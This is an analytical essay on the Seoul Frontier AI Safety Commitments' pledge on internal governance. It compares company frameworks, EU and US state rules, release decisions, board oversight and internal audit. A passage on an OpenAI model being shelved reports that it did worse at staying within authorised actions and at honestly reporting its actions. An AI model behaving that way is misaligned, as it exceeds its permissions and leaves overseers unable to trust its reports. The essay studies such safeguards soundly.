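# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: the pledge on internal accountability and governance

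## What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025) reported that NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined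 on 7 February 2025, just before a follow-up summit in Paris. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows no later change, so the total is twenty. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not signed, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text, which is about two pages long, in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has a preamble, three "outcomes" containing eight numbered commitments, and a few definitions. In the preamble, the companies promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve of the twenty companies had published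 one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which the evaluation group METR keeps up to date.

Commitments I to V, under the first outcome, concern risk management. The companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how their safeguards will keep each model within those thresholds. If no safeguard can do that, they will not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to keep investing in their ability to do these things. The third outcome, with commitments VII and VIII, concerns openness to governments and the public. The second outcome, on accountability, contains only commitment VI.

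### The four duties in commitment VI

In commitment VI, a single sentence, the companies promise to adhere to commitments I to V, including by developing governance frameworks, assigning roles and responsibilities, and providing sufficient resources. These measures are means of keeping the other commitments, so a company with a risk committee, a chief safety officer and a large budget still breaks commitment VI if it releases a model that is over its threshold.

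This pledge requires companies to organise themselves to keep the other five promises. Under commitment IV, for example, a company continues with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. To adhere to that, somebody must receive the test results before the launch date, and somebody must be able to move the date. But several of the five promises are loosely worded, which weakens the duty to keep them. Companies consider outside evaluations and take government input on thresholds only "as appropriate", so a signatory could leave out both and argue that it had adhered.

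The companies committed to "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks". A governance framework sets out who decides about risk, who advises, who checks, and to whom they all answer, whereas a safety framework can consist entirely of thresholds and tests. The pledge does not specify how often the reviews must happen or who must conduct them, so the managers who designed the governance framework may also be the only people who ever review it. The text also does not require internal audit, meaning a unit independent of management that tests whether controls work and reports to the board.

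At a minimum, assigning roles and responsibilities means making a person or group responsible for each task in commitments I to V, including running the evaluations, setting the thresholds, and deciding whether the company may deploy a model or develop it further. The wording does not prevent one executive from holding all of these roles, or the head of a product from certifying that the product is safe. It also does not require that the people responsible have the power to halt development or deployment.

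Under commitment VI, companies must assign "sufficient resources to do so", meaning enough to adhere to commitments I to V. Whether a safety team has sufficient resources therefore depends on whether it can finish its evaluations before models ship, not on whether it has ten people or two hundred. Commitment V also concerns money and effort, but they are for improvement, while commitment VI is about having enough to keep today's promises. A company could fail the test in commitment VI, but nobody is in a position to apply it, since the text sets no minimum for staff, budget or computing power and does not oblige companies to disclose any of them.

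The heading over commitment VI reads "Organisations are accountable" but does not specify to whom, and it mentions no verifier or penalty. Commitment VIII comes closest to outside checking, since companies commit to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether a company follows its framework. A company can keep this commitment by answering that outsiders take no part.

Some of the people who welcomed the Commitments saw them as a first step. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that the voluntary promise would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, read the Commitments more loosely than they were written. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* described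 what a safety framework should contain and linked each component to the numbered commitments. It used the word "should" for most components. But for measures to ensure internal compliance, which it linked to commitments VI, VII and VIII, it wrote that frameworks "may" list them, to the extent feasible and where other documents do not already cover them.

### Having governance and describing it

The Forum linked those three commitments, which obscures a distinction that matters for judging how well companies have kept them. Commitment VI requires that governance exist and work, whereas Commitment VII requires companies to be publicly transparent about how they implement I to VI, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted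 actors such as their home governments.

A company can keep commitment VI and still break commitment VII by publishing nothing about its internal governance. Suppose an independent committee reviews every model, has the staff to do it properly, and has twice delayed a launch, but the company discloses none of this. The exceptions to commitment VII require weighing each piece of information against the risks of publishing it, and it is hard to see how that could justify withholding the mere existence of a committee. The company would also have broken the preamble's promise to publish a framework.

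Suppose another company publishes a clear chart with a safety board, named officers and a path for escalating concerns, but the board never meets and the chief executive releases models on marketing's schedule. This company has broken commitment VI. Whether it has also broken commitment VII depends on how one reads "implementation". If describing the design is enough, the company has complied. The better reading is that it has not, because a chart of a system that does not operate gives the public information about the company's intentions but not about implementation.

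An outsider who could see only the companies' websites would find good governance at the one with the unused chart and none at the one with the working committee, and would therefore rank them the wrong way round. Most of what outsiders can examine is published documents, which are direct evidence on commitment VII but only indirect evidence on commitment VI.

Under the preamble, the companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that they disclose the change and their reasons in public updates. A signatory that abolishes its safety committee and hands the work to one executive can therefore stay within the Commitments by publicly announcing and explaining the change. The Commitments do not require good reasons or advance notice, and they allow the new arrangement to be weaker than the old one.

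The scope of the clause is debatable. On a narrow reading, companies may change only their methods, and the eight numbered promises stay fixed. But the text describes the approaches as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which favours a wider reading, on which the numbered paragraphs are themselves the approaches and only the three short outcomes are permanent. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached their red lines. On the wider reading, they owed the public an explanation for this, while on the narrow one, the promise in commitment IV not to develop or deploy such a model still binds them even if they have explained the change.

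### How later rules restate the pledge

Since 2025, lawmakers and regulators have written versions of the same duties with more detail, more force, or both. The most detailed is the EU Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the experts who led the drafting assumed to be about five to fifteen companies. The chapter's wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies much of what commitment VI leaves out.

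Measure 8.1 of the Code distinguishes four responsibilities for severe risks: overseeing the company's risk processes, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that the processes are adequate. It spreads these over every level of the organisation, from the board to operational teams and auditors. Companies that adopt the following arrangement are presumed compliant. A board committee or an independent council oversees the processes. The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, reports to the board on whether the processes are adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler versions. Under this arrangement, unlike under commitment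 VI, the head of a product cannot be the only person who vouches for its safety.

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee the allocation of resources, including at least people, money, access to information and computing power. It sets no amounts, so whether resources are "appropriate for the systemic risks" is still a matter of judgement, but a company that gives its safety team a generous salary budget and no computing time to run its tests does not meet the measure. Measure 8.3, on a healthy risk culture, has no counterpart in the Seoul text. Its indicators include anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

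The Code treats publication quite differently from the Commitments. Companies must notify the EU's AI Office of their framework, include a changelog with reasons whenever they update it, and record key risk decisions so that the Office can ask for them. They must publish a summarised version of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The imaginary company with the working committee and the blank website could meet these requirements fairly well. The one with the unused chart would struggle, because the Office could ask for records of decisions that its board never took.

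Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, and the other ten are not on the list. The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies that haven't signed the Code must comply with the Act by other means. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance either, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect a year later. Enforcement can include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code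 of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act adds fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The main provisions of California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its governance requirement is hardly more exact than the Seoul text. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten things that a company's framework must describe, one of which is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This item does not mention roles, resources or a board.

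SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so whatever governance the company describes there becomes a legal duty. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that ignores its published governance chart therefore violates the law, and violates it again if it claims to follow the chart. A company that publishes nothing is also in violation, however good its internal system. The Seoul clause on evolving approaches has a counterpart in the requirement to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies may still withhold sensitive information by redacting it, if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The weakness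 of the law is that each company writes the promise it must keep. Lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague chart because it is easier to comply with than a precise one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk says both laws require companies to publish details of their internal governance. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act also required third-party audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

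Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, repeats California's line on internal governance practices almost word for word and requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviation, and assess internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Latham & Watkins expect auditors to examine whether these personnel have enough authority and resources.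 That would be the first legally required outside test in the United States of something close to the Seoul standard of sufficiency. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

| Rule | Duty on internal governance | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitment VI | Governance frameworks, roles, sufficient resources | None | None | Voluntary, since May 2024 |
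| EU Code, Measures 8.1 and 8.2 | Four responsibilities across all levels; four kinds of resources | AI Office can request records | Fines and recalls under the AI Act | Code voluntary; Act enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow own governance practices | No audit | $1 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
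| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | First duties 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer just large enough for SB 53 to apply earns $1 million in less than a day. The Illinois audit may therefore matter more for what it makes public than for any fines that follow. Until the audits begin in 2028, no American law requires a company to let an outsider check whether its safety governance works as described.

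## Who decides: roles and responsibilities

Before a company releases an advanced model, somebody has to test it and write up the risks, somebody may advise on whether the safeguards are good enough, and somebody has to decide whether the company may deploy the model or develop it further. Commitment VI requires companies to assign these jobs but lets one person hold them all. The companies' safety frameworks range from naming two officers who decide together to naming nobody.

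### Four ways of assigning the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. Internal specialists first assess the company's models and draft a Risk Report on the models' dangers and the measures against them. Colleagues, and usually outside experts, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report and the criticism, and together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the deployment or development plans that follow from it.

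Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of possible breaches. The officer is therefore interpreting a policy that is supposed to constrain the decisions of two people, one of whom is the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the chief technology officer. People this senior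 understand the models and have influence, but they also help run the research, which the EU Code's model arrangement separates from monitoring risk.

Who holds these posts has mattered more since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each future level of capability. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, and the policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk from its systems. Anyone with access can check whether a listed control is in place, but whether an argument is strong enough depends on who has to be convinced.

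OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, which reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, then makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" a decision.

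The group has some authority of its own. It approves the company's threat models, decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, and can ask for deeper testing. Its weakness is that leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the short terms as a balance between continuity and "fresh and timely perspectives". But the short terms also let leadership drop an adviser who objects too often by not reappointing them.

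Accounts differ on who tests the models at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, someone is responsible for each kind of risk. In OpenAI's account, the separate assessments also come together under Jain before they reach the advisory group.

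OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, assigns responsibility by legal entity. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where its directors oversee the risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on deployment. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still applying that document's thresholds in September.

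Meta has become more specific about who decides. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team". Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, identifies the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, so employees, journalists and regulators now know which posts to ask about. However, the Chief AI Officer is an awkward choice as a check. When Mark Zuckerberg created the post in 2025, he also put its first holder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the models. A director whose title covers only alignment and risk has less reason to favour a launch, so a lot depends on whether that director can delay one or only advise.

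G42 uses a committee. Its 2025 *Frontier AI Safety Framework* creates a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Building or selling models is not the main job of any of them. On paper, this separates oversight from product work more cleanly than the other three arrangements do and comes closest to what the EU Code recommends, although G42 has not signed the Code. But because four people share the responsibility, it is harder to hold any one of them to account for a bad release. All four also work for the company's management, so they are independent of the product teams but not of the chief executive.

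### Shorter answers, and missing ones

Several signatories say in a sentence or two who decides. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme receive the assessment of a model, with a recommendation, and make the final decision or delegate it. Amazon leaves the decision to its senior leadership, a term that could cover dozens of people. Cohere gives it to its Chief Scientist. That makes one person accountable, but as head of research, the Chief Scientist may well be judging work he or she commissioned.

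Naver makes its final decisions at a higher level than most companies do. A working group on risk management chooses which issues to raise, and the company's board decides them. This gives the working group significant power, because the board cannot rule on an issue that never reaches it. At Magic, a small developer of coding models, the engineers who run the tests must tell both the leadership team and the board if a model passes a threshold. Few other frameworks guard against bad news reaching the chief executive but not the board.

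Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction from Meta. Its February 2025 framework gave examples of bodies that would approve its response to a dangerous capability, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers instead to the "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still do this work, but outsiders can no longer tell, and Google could assign it to a single executive without changing the published framework.

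xAI assigns "risk owners", who are responsible for dealing with particular risks, but does not identify who makes the release decision. Owning a risk and deciding about a launch are different jobs. A risk owner may work hard on safeguards and still have no say over the date.

Google and xAI must tell the European authorities more under the EU Code than they have published, so the EU's AI Office may know who decides at each company, which the public does not.

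### A threshold crossed a week before launch

Suppose a company is a week from launching a model when tests show that the model could give a novice with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon.

At OpenAI, this result would put the model at the "High" threshold for biology. Staff would put the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group could conclude that the model had or had not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. If the model had crossed it, the group would also need a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work, and how much risk remains. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model at this level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group would therefore recommend the launch, ask for further evidence,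 or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

The framework allows a fast track for urgent cases but sets no deadlines. If the group had not finished by Sunday, the rule against deploying without adequate safeguards should delay the launch. But leadership may decide without the group, and could conclude that the safeguards were adequate.

A harder problem arises if the group finishes on time and advises against the launch. The company may not deploy until the safeguards are sufficient, yet the chief executive makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". The framework does not specify whether he may overrule the group's judgment that the safeguards are insufficient. In practice he probably could, unless the board reversed him. The public might never find out that he had overruled the group, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning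 for a deployment decision but not the group's advice, though employees can ask for a summary of it.

A result at the higher "Critical" threshold would leave less room for judgement, because OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for release. So the thresholds can affect what OpenAI does, at least when the evidence is strong and the rule plainly requires it to stop.

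At Anthropic, the same test result would not stop the launch by itself. Anthropic plans to maintain protections for models with this capability, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model. It also recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that such a model will not make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

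The two-person rule also leaves some approvals unclear. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so a launch next Monday would probably fall between two of them. If the model were significantly more capable than those covered by its published risk analyses, the company would publish a separate analysis when it deployed the model, but the policy contains no approval procedure for that analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions. It is unclear whether the chief executive must also approve a launch between reports, and the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The board and the Trust must approve "the Risk Report" when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role, but a launch between reports would have no new Risk Report for them to approve.

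At xAI, the owner of the biological risk would be responsible for reducing it, perhaps by training the model to refuse more requests or by adding filters. The company's framework does not identify who must see the test results, who would confirm that the fix had worked, or who could change the launch date. An outsider could only guess whose view would prevail if the risk owner wanted another two weeks and the product team did not.

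The three companies' procedures would therefore fall short at different points. OpenAI's covers every step until the adviser and the chief executive disagree. Anthropic's covers its regular reports in detail but gives little detail about a single launch, and xAI's does not cover the decision at all.

### Two decisions to stop

Two events in the autumn of 2026 let us compare these written roles with real decisions. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. Jain, the head of safety, said that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what it was authorised to do and one on reporting the actions it had taken, according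 to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Jain gave the reasons for the decision but may not have made it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the decision belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or somebody he had designated. Ray attributes it only to OpenAI. Jackson (2026) does the same in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, and calls it "seemingly unilateral". Under the framework, Altman could have agreed with an advisory group recommendation against release, decided without the group, or designated Jain to decide.

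It is also uncertain whether the framework required the decision. Its thresholds cover capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, not a tendency to deceive. Misbehaviour becomes relevant when a model reaches High or Critical capability in any of those areas, because OpenAI must then also show that its safeguards would hold against the model itself. Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity only weeks earlier, so its successor very probably fell under this rule, and a finding that the safeguards were inadequate would have barred release. But the reasons OpenAI gave were that the model scored worse than its predecessor and missed the company's bar, and the framework does not require a new model to behave at least as well as the last one. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI applied an internal standard stricter than, or at least different from, its published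 one.

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection goes beyond commitment VI, which only requires the company to assign the decision to somebody. But the case gives the objection some support, because if OpenAI had launched the model, its framework would have required it to publish its reasoning but not to get anyone outside the company to agree.

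On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and takes a large share of the computing power. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

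In this case, the public at least knows from Amodei's announcement that one of the two people the policy puts in charge supported the decision. The announcement does not by itself establish what part the Responsible Scaling Officer played. The officer's duties include approving relevant development decisions, so a decision to begin the training run would have needed the officer's approval, but it is less clear that a decision to wait does.

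The *Responsible Scaling Policy* probably did not require the delay. It obliges Anthropic to hold back in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. That would have been hard to show with OpenAI level or close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must then match their precautions. Amodei's stated reasons, improvements to Anthropic's own security and alignment, fit neither situation. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances, and has stated this explicitly since April 2026.

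OpenAI's framework covers decisions of this kind less fully, because most of its procedure starts from a planned deployment. The company has begun to address this. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If it adopts one, it will need to name the person or body that reviews the documentation and decides whether a run may continue, as it has done for launches.

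Both cases count in the companies' favour, since each accepted a delay despite close competition. They are weaker evidence that the assigned roles work, because a chief executive can postpone a product without a safety framework. There is no public sign in either case that the chief executive wanted to go ahead and an adviser objected. The roles would matter most in such a dispute, which is where the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic are least detailed.

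## Oversight, review and resources

Defining roles adds little accountability if nobody can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model that the company's own advisers consider unsafe. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Naver, the directors could stop such a release, though in very different ways.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

OpenAI has the clearest rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured on terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Those terms let the committee halt a release even if the model is within the company's thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and the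 committee's chair may not sit on the operating company's board. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a launch that Sam Altman wanted.

Four OpenAI directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors left the board. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats the episode as a warning about boards that depend on management for information, although he cautions that many details are not public.

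Anthropic's policy has no comparable procedure for reversing a decision. The company's directors have a board's ordinary power to instruct or replace the chief executive, but they usually learn of a decision only after it is made. The Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse approval, but the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer.

Who chooses the directors therefore matters a lot. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before going public, describes two special kinds of share. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The other is a single share, held by a company the seven co-founders formed, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The directors the trust elects could therefore outvote Dario Amodei, and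 the founders could not remove them with that share alone.

The founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, with votes on a few limited matters. The need for their support protects the trust from the founders acting alone, but less so from a chief executive whom the staff would follow, as OpenAI's staff followed Altman. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

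The trustees have no financial reason to favour a launch. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) said they hold no equity in the company. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body may quickly notice a chief executive ignoring procedure, but be slower to side with safety staff in a dispute over ambiguous test results.

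The trust also has to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the share offering, the board had three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one empty trust seat. Because Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties, he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could have won a vote that every trust-elected director opposed.

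At OpenAI and Anthropic, a launch can go ahead unless the directors intervene. Naver's chief executive needs the agreement of the board or its risk management committee before a launch, at least on issues that reach them. As written, Naver's rule is the strongest check of the three.

### The three lines model and internal audit

Most outside directors work part-time and learn about risk from the executives they oversee. Banks and many other companies deal with this problem through the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the model to AI companies. The research and product teams are the first line, because they create the risks and have to manage them. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, help those teams and challenge their work. Internal audit, the third line, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. If a chief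 risk officer tells the board that an AI model's biological risk is low, the head of internal audit should be able to tell the board whether the method behind that conclusion is sound.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Internal audit on its own has somewhat better support. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though perceived risk is a weak substitute for actual risk. Critics think that the extra layers create a false sense of security, because everyone can assume that someone else is in charge.

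Schuett argues for internal audit at AI developers partly because the people who test a model during training often helped to build it and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. A pause is also very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss results, interview the people involved, read the documents, and look for dangerous capabilities that nobody tested for. They could also receive whistleblowers' reports and take them to the board. When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer appeared to have such a unit, although his earlier paper noted that the big technology companies had general internal audit departments.

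One objection is that auditors would not understand the work. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, and no established method exists for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett proposes training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. That will take time, and in the meantime auditors will struggle to judge whether a biology evaluation was well designed. But they could already check whether an advisory group saw the results before the launch date and whether anyone answered its objections. Those checks are useful for commitment VI, which is about whether governance operates.

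Internal audit also takes time and money. Schuett accepts that auditors might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months OpenAI spent on safety work. He replies that rushing is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is poor because investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, while a catastrophic misuse would mostly harm people outside the company. A better reply is that signatories have already promised to hold back models whose risks they cannot contain, so an audit that delays such a model helps the company keep that promise.

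Some worry that audits would leak secrets, since each additional reader of a sensitive report could leak it. This concern applies more to outside auditors than to employees. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see its fully unredacted Risk Reports, but it still promises to share them with at least 200. If a company can trust 200 employees with a report, it can presumably trust a few auditors as well.

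I would give more weight to capture than to any of these objections, because Schuett's own evidence suggests that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. He proposes using outside auditors as well.

### The checks companies have promised

Several signatories have promised checks of this kind, but few have left a public record of them. Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its policy, which makes its record easier to follow than most.

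| Company | Promised check | Public evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Internal audit | No published report |
| G42 | Yearly external audit | No published report |
| Anthropic | Regular internal review of how it carries out its policy | Results of one review, October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Third-party compliance review, roughly once a year | Nothing in its log up to May 2026 |
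| Anthropic | External review of some Risk Reports | METR's review of one section, October 2026 |

Readers can infer little from Microsoft's silence about internal audits, because internal auditors normally report to the board, not the public. Microsoft also made only a general promise that its safety framework falls under its ordinary corporate governance, which includes internal audit. Nothing requires the auditors to examine the framework in any particular year.

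Anthropic's compliance review checks only whether the company followed its procedures. It should catch a late evaluation or a report that never reached the board, but it would pass a bad decision that followed every step. Anthropic promises to commission the review but not to publish it, so the lack of published results does not prove that no review took place.

The external reviews of Risk Reports go further, because reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and may publish their disagreements. The trust approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic must obtain a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it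 and have 30 days to comment, so a critical review would probably come too late to affect the current decision but could influence the next one.

### Reporting a breach

Employees may know about a breach before any auditor does. At Anthropic, they can report one anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. The board receives quarterly updates and must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect anyone who reports a breach from retaliation, and that no non-disparagement agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. In early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

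If a report concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no matching rule for the chief executive, the other person who makes release decisions. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous reporting channel, and to share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Employees in other jobs have less protection under that law.

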